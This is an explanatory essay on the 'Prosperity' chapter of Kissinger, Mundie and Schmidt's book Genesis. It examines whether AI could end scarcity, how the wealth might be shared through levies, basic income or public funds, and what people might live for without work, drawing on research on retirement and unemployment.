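# Genesis on AI-driven abundance and human meaning without scarcity or work

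## What is Genesis, and where does its chapter on prosperity fit?

*Genesis: Artificial Intelligence, Hope, and the Human Spirit* (2024), by Henry Kissinger, Craig Mundie and Eric Schmidt, is a book about how artificial intelligence (AI) may change politics, war, the economy and science, and what may become of human beings. In the sixth chapter, "Prosperity", the authors argue that AI could make wealth plentiful and much human labor unnecessary. They then ask how people would share the wealth and what they would live for.

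### The authors and the making of the book

Kissinger left Germany as a Jewish refugee in 1938, served in the US Army during the Second World War and taught history and government at Harvard for two decades. He then became National Security Advisor and Secretary of State under Presidents Nixon and Ford. His co-authors came from the technology industry. Schmidt joined Google in 2001 and led it as chief executive and later executive chairman. Mundie spent 22 years at Microsoft and retired in 2014 as its chief research and strategy officer. Hachette Book Group's page for *Genesis* lists him as an investor in and adviser to young companies in AI, biotechnology and fusion energy, so at least one of the three had a financial stake in the future the book describes.

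Kissinger came to AI at 93, when Schmidt talked him into hearing a lecture on it at the 2016 meeting of the Bilderberg group, a private yearly conference of politicians, executives and academics, as Smith recounts in a review, *Genesis*. Two years later he published an essay in *The Atlantic*, "How the Enlightenment Ends". It starts with the printing press, which let empirical knowledge displace religious doctrine, and reason gradually replaced faith, according to teaching slides on the essay by Wollowski (2024). Kissinger thought AI was reversing that sequence. Printing had spread ideas that philosophers already held, whereas his own period had produced "a potentially dominating technology in search of a guiding philosophy". He developed the theme in *The Age of AI* (2021), written with Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher, a computer scientist and dean at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

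Schmidt also introduced Kissinger to Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who lead the AI companies Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In *Henry Kissinger and His Last Book*, Losey retells a story that Schmidt told in an interview with the Nixon Foundation. Kissinger asked to test Anthropic's latest models, and Amodei told him to come up with a prompt. Kissinger requested a new religion that would spread fast in the present age, and the model answered with a detailed plan. Schmidt believes this was when Kissinger grasped the power of the technology.

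Schmidt says that Kissinger led the writing and editing of *Genesis* and finished the last chapter in the week before he died on 29 November 2023, at the age of 100. But in the tribute at the front of the book, Mundie and Schmidt write that Kissinger worked on it, his twenty-second, until his last breath, and that, at his request, they then set out to complete what he had begun. Both accounts can be true, but they leave open how much of the text Kissinger saw in its final form. Little, Brown published the book on 19 November 2024.

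The title page also lists a fourth name, as "with Eleanor Runde". Publishers commonly use "with" for someone who helped write a book but was not one of its principal authors. The copyright line names only Kissinger's estate, Mundie and Schmidt. Smith lists Runde as the editor.

### "Prosperity" and its three questions

The book has three parts. The first, "In the Beginning", contains chapters on discovery, the brain and reality. The second, "The Four Branches", has a chapter each on politics, security, prosperity and science. "Prosperity" is chapter 6, on pages 137 to 160. The last part, "The Tree of Life", is a single chapter on strategy. A short conclusion follows.

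According to the summary that the blog survival8 published as *Prosperity (Ch.6)* (2026), "Prosperity" asks three questions. The first is whether AI can end scarcity, the ordinary economic condition in which there is less of something than people want, so a society has to ration it by price, rank or rule. Abundance, its opposite here, is a state in which goods and services are so cheap and plentiful that people need not work to live well. This definition concerns living standards, so some things can still be scarce. *Genesis* singles out land as an asset whose supply is fixed, in a passage that readers have posted among Goodreads' *Genesis Quotes*.

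Genesis next considers who gets the wealth. The companies that build and run AI might keep it, or governments might tax those companies, or tax land, and distribute the money. Survival8 also mentions a more experimental idea, a worldwide financial system that would pay each person a share of what AI produces. The best-known scheme of this general kind is universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone, with no means test or work requirement. Genesis does not assume that the wealth will be shared generously. It observes that the benefits and control of advanced AI have so far gone to very few people, and asks, "Will they give up their advantages?"

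Finally, Genesis asks what people will do once they no longer have to earn a living. Some might take up art, sport or study, and others might withdraw into virtual worlds built to their taste. It calls the bad outcome passivity, meaning that people stop thinking, choosing and acting because AI does these things for them.

The third question depends on the other two. For someone who has lost a job to a machine and has no other income, the problem is poverty rather than how to fill a free life. Genesis accepts this dependence and makes its hope that people will go on working for "pleasure and pride" conditional on societies first building systems for distribution, connection, participation and education.

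### Dignity

Genesis treats passivity as a problem even if the passive are comfortable and content. Its reason rests on an idea of human dignity that it develops some fifty pages after "Prosperity", in the chapter on strategy. That chapter opens with a choice: "Will we become more like them, or will they become more like us?" Genesis considers it generally undesirable to redesign the human body and brain to keep pace with machines. The alternative is to make machines more like people, which requires people to state what is worth copying. On page 205, Genesis proposes to begin with a definition of dignity.

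Genesis draws on Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), the German philosopher on whom Kissinger wrote part of his undergraduate thesis at Harvard. For Kant, people have worth because they can reason about right and wrong and act on the result, so nobody may treat another person merely as a means to an end. An employer may use a worker's labor, but may not treat the worker as nothing more than a source of it. Kant also separated dignity from price. Something with a price can be replaced by something else of the same value, but a being with dignity has no equivalent. This distinction matters because AI could push the price of human work toward zero without, on Kant's view, changing the worker's dignity.

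*Genesis* gives two practical reasons for a shared definition, in a passage that the blog Technology Reading Note reproduces as *Defining Humanity* (2025). Without one, people could not agree on when someone was using AI to violate human dignity, so they could not respond together. They also could not tell whether an AI had become a being with dignity, which would deserve its own standard of treatment.

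In Genesis, dignity belongs to creatures who are "born vulnerable and mortal", who are therefore full of insecurity and fear, and who "can and do" use their freedom to choose what they conceive as good over what they conceive as evil. Kant requires only the capacity to choose this way, but by adding "and do", Genesis also requires having exercised it. It therefore describes dignity as something that people achieve, and that those who can achieve it should.

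The idea that dignity takes practice connects it to life without work, because a passive life then puts dignity at risk. If every rational being simply possessed dignity, a person who let AI make every decision would still have all of it, and a critic would have to object on other grounds. *Genesis* asks whether its definition requires urging passive people to become active, and answers yes: "we may expect—or even demand" that people keep and use the power of conscious choice (p. 207). *Demand* is a strong word to address to adults who have harmed nobody, and it fits poorly with the freedom that the definition is supposed to honor, since a person might freely and thoughtfully choose a quiet life in which a machine handles most things.

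By the same definition, AI probably has no dignity. Genesis argues that an AI is not born, does not die, feels neither insecurity nor fear, and has no inclinations of its own that it could resist. It compares a chatbot that jokes and tells stories about its past to Hamlet, a combination of words that presents a picture of a human being and cannot make a new choice. The comparison is weakened by the fact that Shakespeare fixed Hamlet's lines four centuries ago, while an AI system produces new sentences and actions in situations nobody scripted. Genesis would presumably answer that the AI still has nothing at stake. That answer needs an account of what feeling is and how to detect it, which the definition does not supply.

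Genesis concedes other problems with its account of dignity. A conscious but unresponsive patient makes no visible choices, yet Genesis wants to count such a patient as having dignity, so it suggests that dignity, once won, is not lost. This works for an adult who has fallen ill, but not for a newborn or for someone whose disability has always ruled out moral choice, because neither has won any dignity yet. Kant's emphasis on rational capacity has trouble with the same cases, but the emphasis on achievement in Genesis makes the problem worse. Genesis also quotes the nineteenth-century philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer, who dismissed dignity as the watchword of "perplexed and empty-headed moralists", and admits that the idea may be vague enough to please everybody. It defends dignity as a starting point that international agreements and the major religions already share.

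### Ferguson's foreword

The historian Niall Ferguson, Kissinger's biographer, wrote the foreword in July 2024. He attributes the book's optimism to Mundie and Schmidt, whom he describes as leading technological innovators, and its recurring warnings to Kissinger.

Several of the hopes he attributes to the two technologists concern prosperity. In his account, they hope that people could use AI to create "a new baseline of human wealth and well-being", and that this would "ease if not eliminate the strains of labor, class, and conflict". He also cites their hope for greater equality among people of different race, sex, nationality and family background. Against these hopes he sets the fear that human survival is at stake, along with six scenarios for the race to build a superior intelligence, none of them attractive. In one, the companies that own AI gather enough economic, military and political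 power to dominate everyone else, which would let them decide who gets the wealth.

Ferguson has good grounds for tracing the alarm to Kissinger. Kissinger made his name in 1957 with *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy*, a study of how to keep a new weapon from destroying the countries that owned it, and in his 2018 essay he already worried that AI might return people to unquestioning acceptance of authority. In May 2023, six months before his death, he said publicly that he wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI as he had once done for nuclear arms, though he called AI a "totally new problem", as Bove (2023) reported in *Henry Kissinger says he wants to call attention to the dangers of AI*. Ferguson writes that Kissinger's last project was to start talks between the United States and China on limiting AI weapons.

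Still, this division is Ferguson's reading, and as Kissinger's biographer he is apt to recognize Kissinger's hand. *Genesis* does not say who wrote what. It presents the sentence about a new baseline of wealth as the belief of all three authors, and Losey cites the same page, 148, for their worry that a great many people could become "primarily passive consumers of AI-generated content". The hope is also more guarded than the label of optimism suggests. *Genesis* says that AI could "conceivably" create this wealth, and that conflict would ease only if the right economic and political scheme came about. If Schmidt is right that Kissinger led the writing and editing, it is hard to treat "Prosperity" as the work of the technologists without Kissinger.

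Ferguson sympathizes with the warnings. He notes that scientists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and that it was put to military use before peaceful use. The world now has about 12,500 nuclear warheads and 436 working reactors. He concludes that it would be a serious mistake to assume that people will put AI to constructive use. Comparing the number of warheads and reactors is a rough measure of how people have used fission, since a single reactor can supply a large city for decades while nearly all warheads have sat unused. But the comparison is directly relevant to "Prosperity", because physicists had shown that fission could provide plentiful energy, and fear of accidents and rivalry between states did much to determine how far anyone benefited.

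He has since moved further in that direction. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) returns to Kissinger's 1957 book as the model for the thinking AI now requires, and calls for a détente between Washington and Beijing built on AI arms control. He is less sure about the economy, writing in June 2026 that consequences such as mass unemployment "have yet to materialize and may not".

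## Why do the authors expect abundance, and how would it be shared?

Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt expect abundance because they think a shortage of intelligence has always held the economy back. According to survival8's summary of "Prosperity", they argue that intelligence drives invention and that AI can supply far more of it than humans can. Inventions would therefore come faster, and better factories, materials and energy systems would make production cheaper. Machines that can design goods and run the factories would also take over most of the labor, until people no longer needed a job to live well.

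The authors describe a new baseline of wealth for the whole world. AI could bring teaching, medical diagnosis and automated building to villages that have few teachers, doctors or builders, so birthplace would matter far less. Natural resources might matter less too. *Publishers Weekly*, in a review that found little evidence in the book, says the authors suggest AI could devise cheap "synthetic substitutes" for oil and gas. With these, a country without oil wells would no longer be short of fuel.

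Genesis uses the game of Go to show that AI can add to human ideas as well as copy them. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, played the Korean champion Lee Sedol and made a move that professionals took for a mistake. It turned out to be a strong idea that people had overlooked, and survival8 reports that Lee reacted with wonder. The match is good evidence that a machine can discover something new, but discovery is unusually easy in Go. The rules never change, every game has a clear result, and a computer can quickly play millions of games against itself. Each test of a new battery, by contrast, takes time and materials, so AI may come up with ideas much faster than anybody can test them.

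The authors also tell a story in which abundance ends badly. In the *Kalevala*, the Finnish national epic, a magical machine called the Sampo produces endless grain, salt and gold. One ruler keeps it for herself, others fight her for it, and it sinks to the bottom of the sea. The machine can produce everything the technologists hope for, but most people still get nothing because someone else owns it. Both survival8 and SoBrief, a service that publishes book summaries, describe the authors' use of this myth.

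### What would stay scarce

Cheap intelligence can lower only the part of a price that pays for intelligence or labor. Suppose labor makes up 60% of the cost of a new house, including the work of making the bricks and cement, and land makes up the rest. If labor becomes free, the price falls by at most 60%. It may fall by less, because buyers can use what they save on construction to outbid each other for the land.

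Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, has used the example of a house to show how cheap things might become. Robots would build it with solar power and materials from the site, so construction would cost little more than renting the robots. But he assumes the buyer already owns the land, so his example leaves out the part of a house's price that AI can do least to lower.

Some services may also be harder to make abundant. In the Centre for the Governance of AI's seminar *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), the host, Anton Korinek, asked the economist William Gale to explain Baumol's cost disease. A haircut takes about as long as it did 300 years ago, yet barbers' wages have to keep up with wages in trades where productivity has risen, or the barbers would leave. So haircuts get more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Gale thought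 health care and education might improve more slowly than computing for a similar reason, because they need a lot of human contact. A capable robot barber or AI doctor would remove the problem, except where customers are paying for a human's presence.

AI also needs electricity, chips and buildings. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Altman calls energy the binding constraint on chip-building. Voters can be another constraint. In *A Piece of the Machine* (2026), the British member of parliament Liam Byrne reports growing opposition to data centers in the United States, with both the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the Republican governor of Texas calling for a halt to new ones. Better designs may ease the shortage of energy and chips, but that would take time, and in the argument of *Genesis*, AI supplies the intelligence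 before cheap energy arrives.

Invention can replace a scarce resource like oil with a synthetic fuel, but it can't make positional goods abundant, because people value them for being things others lack, like the house with the best view in town. Altman told the GovAI seminar that he believes "the human desire for status is unlimited", and he expects people with more money than they need to keep spending it on status. The forecast of abundance could still be right, but this makes it harder to believe that abundance would end struggles over class and rank.

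Falling prices do not guarantee that people can buy more, because wages could fall faster, as Windfall Trust's *The Missing Institution* warns. If prices drop by 30% and a worker's pay drops by half, the pay buys about 71% of what it bought before (0.5 ÷ 0.7).

### Are machines taking over the work?

Evidence about what AI can do has moved quickly in the authors' favor. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). Anthropic reported 41.3% for its newest model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). But the index tests separate projects, each with a written brief and a finished product, and much of an ordinary job consists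 of things nobody puts in a brief.

Machines do not yet appear to be taking over the American labor market. Employers had 7.7 million job openings in October 2026, the most since May 2024, according to *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (Xinhua, 2026). Openings don't show how many people were hired, though, and other signs are weaker. *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, 2026) put unemployment at 4.0% in a month when payrolls shrank slightly. In July, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) described a surge in layoffs at technology companies. Together, these figures fit a weak patch in hiring about as well as the start of automation.

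Capable agents can coexist with a fairly normal job market. The blog Continuations argues that modern economics has obscured what abundance means, and that people confuse what a technology could do with the outcomes they observe. Firms have to reorganize before they can use an agent well, and customers and regulators have to accept it. Gale pointed out at the seminar that people had kept finding work through 250 years of technological change, but he worried about the speed of AI. If driverless cars replaced every Uber driver overnight, the drivers would be in serious trouble, whereas over many years they could move into other jobs. A low unemployment rate in 2026 is weak evidence of whether the change will be sudden or gradual.

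### Who would own the gains

If machines do take over production, the easiest course is to leave the wealth with the companies that build and run AI. The case for this is that profit pays for investment, and competition should pass some of the savings on to customers. But the rest would go to shareholders. International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026) reported that the richest 1% of Americans hold more than half of the country's stock wealth. Berggruen and Gardels cite research on American wealth from 1949 to 2016 which found that rich households mostly own businesses, the middle class mostly owns housing, and the working class has little to invest. Most families would therefore gain little from a boom in AI shares.

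Governments could instead tax the companies or the land. Taxing land has the advantage that owners cannot move it abroad and the tax does not reduce its supply. A tax on robots is harder to defend because "robot" is hard to define. Gale said at the GovAI seminar that he did not know what a robot was. If the word covers every labor-saving device, it includes washing machines. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that taxing computing power or tokens (the small pieces of text by which AI companies measure use) would penalize people for adopting the technology that is supposed to make them rich.

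The boldest option in *Genesis*, according to Smith, is to distribute "divisible units of wealth" generated by AI models directly to people around the world. The phrase could mean a cash payment, a share in a company or a claim that people can sell. Shares are property, so they are harder to take away than cash payments, which a government can cut in its next budget. But a poor family may have to sell its shares before they are worth much.

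Other summaries list further possibilities. Shortform's *1-Page PDF Summary of Genesis* mentions sharing digital resources and changing intellectual property rules, and SoBrief mentions time-limited exclusive rights. These would presumably work like a patent, with the owner profiting for some years before everyone may use the invention. That could greatly widen access to drugs and materials that AI discovers, but it would help less with the AI models themselves if they go out of date before the rights expire.

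### Altman's levy, worked through

Altman proposed a more specific scheme in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. The title refers to the observation that the number of transistors engineers fit on a chip doubles about every two years, and Altman expects the cost of intelligence to fall at a similar pace. Survival8, SoBrief and Shortform do not connect his scheme with "Prosperity". Survival8 does list "growth and inclusivity" as the two goals of the AI era, which Altman had earlier called the conditions of a stable economy, but the pairing is too common to be evidence that the authors took it from him.

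Gardels explains in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* that, under the scheme, companies above a certain size would hand over 2.5% of their market value every year and could pay in shares. Citizens over 18 would receive the proceeds, according to nishio's summary in *Moore's Law for Everything*. Altman also wanted a tax on land, which the following sums exclude.

The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, closed at 7,404 on December 1, 2026, Xinhua reported. At the end of 2024 it stood at about 5,882, and its companies were worth about $50 trillion. If their value has risen in line with the index, it is now about $63 trillion. The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so:

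$63 trillion × 0.025 = $1.575 trillion a year

$1.575 trillion ÷ 270 million ≈ $5,800 per adult a year

A levy on AI companies alone would raise much less. Hale (2026), in *The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us*, reported that Sanders wants the public to own half of the major ones. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, puts the value of that half at $7 trillion, so the whole would be worth $14 trillion. Many of these companies are also in the S&P 500, so the two rows below overlap. The last column divides the same money among the world's roughly 5.9 billion adults.

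| Companies paying | Value | Yearly levy | Per US adult | Per adult worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | $63 trillion | $1.575 trillion | $5,800 | $270 |
| Major AI companies | $14 trillion | $350 billion | $1,300 | $60 |

A payment of $5,800 a year is too little to live on in the United States, where the federal poverty guideline for a single person was $15,650 in 2025. To pay every adult $15,650, the companies would have to be worth about $169 trillion, 2.7 times their current value. They would reach that in a little over ten years if their value grew by 10% a year after inflation. So the levy can replace wages only if AI has already made the companies far more valuable, as Altman expects it to. If they grow less than he expects, the levy would still be a useful supplement to wages.

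The true yield would probably be lower, because investors would pay less for shares that lose part of their claim every year. In a simple model, a share that returns 5% of its price in cash each year sells for 20 times that cash (1 ÷ 0.05). If the levy takes another 2.5% of the holding each year, the price falls to about 13 times the cash (1 ÷ 0.075). That one-third drop in price would reduce the $5,800 to about $3,900. The 5% is only an assumption, and a different rate would change the exact figure, but the yield would still fall.

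The levy does have one clear advantage over a profits tax, because a company without profits can still hand over shares. According to the article in Fortune, AI companies' share prices have risen far ahead of their taxable profits.

### Who could collect the money?

A company may train a model in California, run it in Ireland and sell it in Brazil. Each country has some claim to tax the company, which has a reason to move its headquarters to whichever taxes it least. Altman proposed taxing companies according to the share of their revenue that comes from the United States, wherever they are based. Gale thought this kind of problem could be solved, since the US already taxes foreign companies on their American income.

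But a tax based on local sales raises the most in countries that already buy the most, so a poor country with few paying customers would collect very little. Altman agreed that the world would eventually need a global solution, but he said a single worldwide rate was probably "a pipe dream", because at least one country would always invite the companies in. Gale expected that, in the meantime, resources would flow toward the United States and Europe if they led in AI.

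This is a serious difficulty for the hope that birthplace will matter less. Jenny Xiao, who raised the question at the seminar, noted that many developing countries had caught up by offering cheap labor, which rich countries will no longer need if AI does the work. Answering a later question, Altman suggested, with low confidence, that countries with low wages today would benefit most from AI. That could be true of medical advice over a phone, but only for people who have phones. According to SoBrief's notes on the book, more than 2.6 billion people had no internet access in 2023. The worldwide figures in the table also suggest that a global dividend would need a great deal of political will. To give every adult on Earth even $270 a year, American companies would have to pay out $1.575 trillion annually, and American voters would have to let more than 95% of it leave the country.

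Owners may also find ways to escape or control the scheme. Huang and Manning argue in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* that by the time a country needs large-scale redistribution, the people who own the AI economy may be too powerful to tax. Workers now have leverage because they can strike and because governments depend on their taxes. That leverage weakens if machines do the work and citizens live on what the state gives them.

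California has already had a smaller version of this dispute. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that Governor Gavin Newsom was working behind the scenes to stop a proposed tax on billionaires. Representative Ro Khanna supported the tax but did not want it to cover voting shares or stakes that owners cannot easily sell. Founders of private AI companies hold much of their wealth in those forms, so the exemption could spare the people a tax on AI wealth most needs to reach.

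Kaushik Basu, a former chief economist of the World Bank, proposes a "universal basic share", a ceiling on how much of the world's wealth any person or small group may hold (Basu, 2026). The ceiling directly addresses the concentration of power, which a cash payment does not. But a government strong enough to enforce it could probably have collected the tax, so the proposal requires first overcoming the obstacle it is meant to remove.

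### Income or ownership?

Gale told the GovAI seminar that studies suggest universal basic income (UBI) reduces work only slightly, which is a good answer to the common objection that people would stop working. He said the good of making sure people have food and shelter far outweighs that drop, and he would combine UBI with wage subsidies. The studies took place in economies where most people still had jobs, so they are weaker evidence about a country in which nearly everyone lives on the payment.

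Huang and Manning object that if most people live on UBI, they depend on the government not to reduce it and have little left to bargain with. They propose predistribution instead, which means spreading skills, technology and ownership before inequality grows, so that people share in the income from the start. They think UBI can serve the same purpose if it comes early enough for people to invest the money in themselves.

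Altman prefers ownership for a more psychological reason. He said people who get $3,000 in cash may resent Amazon's founder when the company's shares go up, while people who get one share will be pleased. Gale thought the choice would make little difference in the short run, but that over ten or twenty years people would be more likely to save shares than cash. Shares also fall, and people who depend on them for food will not be pleased to own them when that happens.

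A public wealth fund could soften this by holding many investments and paying citizens from the returns. In 2026, OpenAI proposed one that would invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI. Gardels notes that OpenAI did not specify where the initial money would come from. Byrne has called for a National AI Dividend Fund in Britain. Sanders's plan is far more abrupt than Altman's levy because it would take a 50% stake at the start. Under the levy, private owners keep 97.5% of their stake each year, so if the public kept all the shares it received, it would own about 22% after ten years and half after about 27.

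Stanciuc reports that 69% of Americans surveyed supported making AI companies give half of their stock to a public fund. But Cameron objects that AI companies differ from the industries that usually pay for such funds, and the comparison with Norway supports this. Norway taxes its oil at 78%, according to Huang and Manning, and its fund invests the money abroad, which protects the country if oil prices collapse. A fund full of AI shares would instead tie public income to the AI industry.

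A public stake in AI companies could also make the government less willing to regulate them, since any rule that hurt the companies would cost citizens money. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may want a fund partly as insurance against regulation. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that critics of government stakes overlook the "civic dividends". Much depends on whether the public's shares carry votes, because without them citizens would receive the money while the present owners still decided what the machines do.

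## What would people live for if they did not need to work?

Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt are fairly relaxed about the end of paid work. Near the end of "Prosperity", on pages 158 and 159, they write that their concern about passivity "is not about the human loss of paid work". Being passive is different from being out of work. An office worker may forward whatever an AI drafts without reading it, while a man with no job may be raising three children and running the village choir.

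The authors then point to people who already live without needing to work. "We call them the rich and the retired," they write, in a passage that Losey quotes at length. They imply that if these people find things to do, others probably would too.

Genesis acknowledges that the change would be jarring at first, because some people would feel that machines had taken away their main source of fulfillment. But it calls this "likely a problem of transition rather than a permanent challenge". Given time, it expects people to choose to persevere, in new pursuits or as partners of AI, and to excel as "thinkers and doers". Nobody would have to preach at them, because the book expects the choice to come from human instinct.

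Genesis then expresses the hope that people will work "for pleasure and pride", provided that societies establish "the needed systems for distribution, connection, participation, and education". This condition implies that instinct alone would not keep people active, so the forecast depends on what governments and communities build, and on whether they build it before the jobs disappear.

### What the four systems would have to do

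The sentence names the four systems without describing them, so a reader has to infer their tasks from the problem. Distribution, whose task is the clearest, would have to give people an income they can count on, by one of the routes the chapter considers. Reliability matters as well as the amount, since someone who fears a cut next year is unlikely to start a five-year project.

Connection could mean internet access or human company. The authors' hope of AI lessons for remote villages suggests they had at least the internet in mind, but internet access would also bring the AI-generated entertainment they worry about. People who lose their jobs also lose their colleagues, and would need some other regular reason to meet people, which growing richer does not provide. The economist Betsey Stevenson, in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, cites survey data in which Americans' average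 time with friends fell from 60 minutes a day in 2003 to 20 in 2020. The pandemic explains only part of the drop.

A system for participation would have to let people join things where their presence changes the result, such as a town council that can spend money or a club that would fold without its volunteers. Stevenson reports a Japanese government survey in which *ikigai*, the everyday word for what makes life worth living, was only weakly related to income and much more strongly related to volunteering and community involvement. Volunteering may not be the cause, because people who already have a sense of purpose are probably quicker to volunteer.

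The purpose of education would have to change. The summary by survival8 mentions a shift from job training toward curiosity, critical thinking and moral reflection. Many students, though, put up with algebra because they expect it to lead to a job. Stevenson describes how the United States sent its young people to high school in the early twentieth century as farms needed fewer hands. She considers this a success for both well-being and wages, but those students had better jobs waiting for them. If there were no jobs to prepare for, schools would have to give students another reason to learn difficult subjects.

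### Dignity without a paycheck

Genesis bases dignity on moral choice rather than earning, so a layoff cannot take it away. An accountant who loses her job to a machine can still keep her promises and stand up for a neighbor. But if she asks an AI whom to forgive and how to vote, and does whatever it says, she has stopped making the moral choices that dignity depends on, which she could do just as easily while employed. Genesis therefore presents passivity as a much greater danger than job loss.

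Many adults make their most serious moral choices at work. A nurse decides whether to report a colleague's mistake, and an engineer decides whether to sign off on a bridge. Without the job, the nurse has the same capacity to choose but fewer choices that matter to anyone else. Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt want people to exercise that capacity, so participation is the most important of the four systems for their idea of dignity.

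### Are the rich and the retired a fair comparison?

Most rich people work, so they are an imperfect example of life without work. Business Insider reported on a Dutch study in which millionaires and the general population both spent between 16% and 19% of their time working. The millionaires had more control over their jobs and spent less time on passive leisure such as napping and watching television (24.3% compared with 30.2%). These figures give some support to the authors' faith in instinct, since people who could afford to stop kept working. But energetic people may also be more likely to become millionaires, and the study can't show what the rich would do if nobody had any use for their work.

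Retirement is a better test, and the evidence on it is mixed. In *The Effects of Retirement on Sense of Purpose in Life*, Yemiscigil, Powdthavee and Whillans (2021) used American Social Security incentives to separate the effect of retiring from differences between people who retire and people who don't. They found that retiring increased people's sense of purpose by a sizable amount. The gain came from poorer people who left jobs they disliked, so it is evidence about the effects of bad jobs as much as the effects of free time.

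*What Is the Purpose in Retiring?* (Best and Hill, 2020) surveyed 558 people in Hawaii and found the opposite pattern. Fully retired people reported less purpose than those still working, while partly retired people reported about as much as the workers. This is weaker evidence about cause, because illness can both push people out of work and lower their sense of purpose. But it fits the idea that a small amount of work is enough to maintain a sense of purpose.

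The Finnish cohort study *Changes in life satisfaction during the transition to retirement* measured separate parts of life satisfaction. Overall satisfaction rose slightly, by 0.19 standard deviations. Most of that came from life feeling easier (0.3). People found their lives barely more interesting (0.06), which would do little to reassure critics who worry about passivity.

What people do with their free time seems to matter. In *Does being active mean being purposeful in older adulthood?*, Lewis and Hill followed older Americans from 2008 to 2016 and found that they reported a stronger sense of purpose at times when they did more leisure activities. Whether people choose to stop working matters too. According to the research reviewed in *The Impact of Retirement on Happiness and Loneliness in Poland*, people who retire against their will tend to be lonelier and less satisfied. A worker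 who loses his job to AI at 45 is in a similar position but has no pension.

Retired people also have a career behind them, so nobody asks a retired bus driver to justify a morning in the garden. A 22-year-old who has never had a job, and never will, has no past work to justify doing the same.

### What the unemployed lose

The long-term unemployed are a less encouraging comparison. In the 1930s the social psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian town that had lost its industry. One woman said she wanted to return to the factory, and "not only for the money", because alone at home "one isn't really alive". Jahoda later argued that, besides pay, a job gives people a structure for the day, contact with others, a sense of being useful, status and activity.

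Paul, Scholl and colleagues (2023), in *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health*, combined the results of many studies to test her theory. Employed people had more of all five than the unemployed. People outside the labor force, including students, homemakers and retirees, were in between. They also have no job, so something other than the lack of a job must be making the unemployed worse off.

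The most telling evidence comes from people who go straight from unemployment to retirement. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2011) uses a German survey that asked the same people every year from 1984 to 2009 to rate their satisfaction with their lives from 0 to 10. The paper compares people who had been unemployed for at least two years before retiring with people who retired from a job.

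| Before retirement | People | Satisfaction in the last year before | Satisfaction after retiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 2,115 | 7.17 | 7.16 |
| Long-term unemployed | 696 | 6.12 | 6.47 |

The unemployed gained 0.35 points when they retired, although their days hardly changed, since they had no job before or after. Catherine Rampell, in a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What happens when the unemployed retire?* (2014), put the gain at about twice the increase in happiness that newlyweds experience.

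Hetschko and his colleagues explain the gain by identity. Society expects able-bodied people of working age to have jobs, and unemployed people fall short of that expectation until they retire, when it no longer applies to them. In their poster on the study, they report that the gain was even larger when outside rules, rather than the person's own choice, set the time of retirement, as they would expect if retiring caused it. The gain was also larger for men, on whom the expectation to work probably falls harder. Among people with no earlier spell of unemployment, men who retired from unemployment gained 0.41 points more than similar men who retired from jobs, while women gained almost nothing extra. But women who had been unemployed before did benefit, so the difference between the sexes isn't consistent across groups.

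The gain in satisfaction remained after the economists controlled for health, job search and income, which rose by an average of 6.2% when the unemployed retired. In a column for VoxEU, they conclude that lost identity accounts for most of the long-term psychological harm of unemployment, because retirement returned people to their level of satisfaction before they lost their jobs. The effect looks smaller in the table, where retirement closed only about a third of the gap between the groups. Some of the remaining gap must reflect the poorer health, schooling and income of people who end up unemployed for years.

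Hetschko and colleagues also cite a finding that the long-term unemployed felt about as good as employed people over the course of an ordinary day, because they filled the hours with things more enjoyable than work. But they were much less satisfied with their lives as a whole. A person who passively consumed endless AI entertainment could likewise enjoy each day and still be dissatisfied with their life.

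The identity explanation is partly good news for *Genesis*. If unemployment hurts because it breaks a norm, it should hurt less when the norm weakens. Hetschko and his colleagues point to British research in which the unemployed suffered less in regions where more people were out of work. Retirement shows that a society can make idleness respectable. Bradford DeLong, in *The Permanent Problem of the Human Race*, draws the lesson that people need a valued social identity more than they need riches or even work. He thinks societies will have to create new stages of life, besides schooling, child-rearing and retirement, that bring purpose and respect. The German retirees are limited evidence that this is possible for the young, because those who retired early due to unemployment needed at least 15 years in the pension system and so had a working past to retire from.

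### Cash or a job

An experiment in the Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh separates income from work more clearly. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 745 refugees to three groups. The first group got a part-time job walking around the camp and tallying their neighbors' activities, which took about two and a half hours a day, three days a week, for eight weeks. The second group got the same money without the job, and the third got only a small fee for answering surveys.

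The job raised a combined index of well-being by 0.21 units over the third group. Cash alone raised it by 0.06, which could easily be due to chance. Workers were also ten percentage points less likely to be depressed. Although they were very poor, 69% were willing at the end to work another week for nothing, and most of those would do so rather than take about $2.50 for an easier activity.

This result counts against the view that a basic income would be enough, and fairly strongly supports the idea that people will work without pay. But the researchers warn against applying it to other settings. Bangladesh bars the refugees from formal employment, and they had spent about eight hours of a typical waking day napping or sitting idle. People in rich countries who have other things to do, such as gardening or playing football, might miss a job less.

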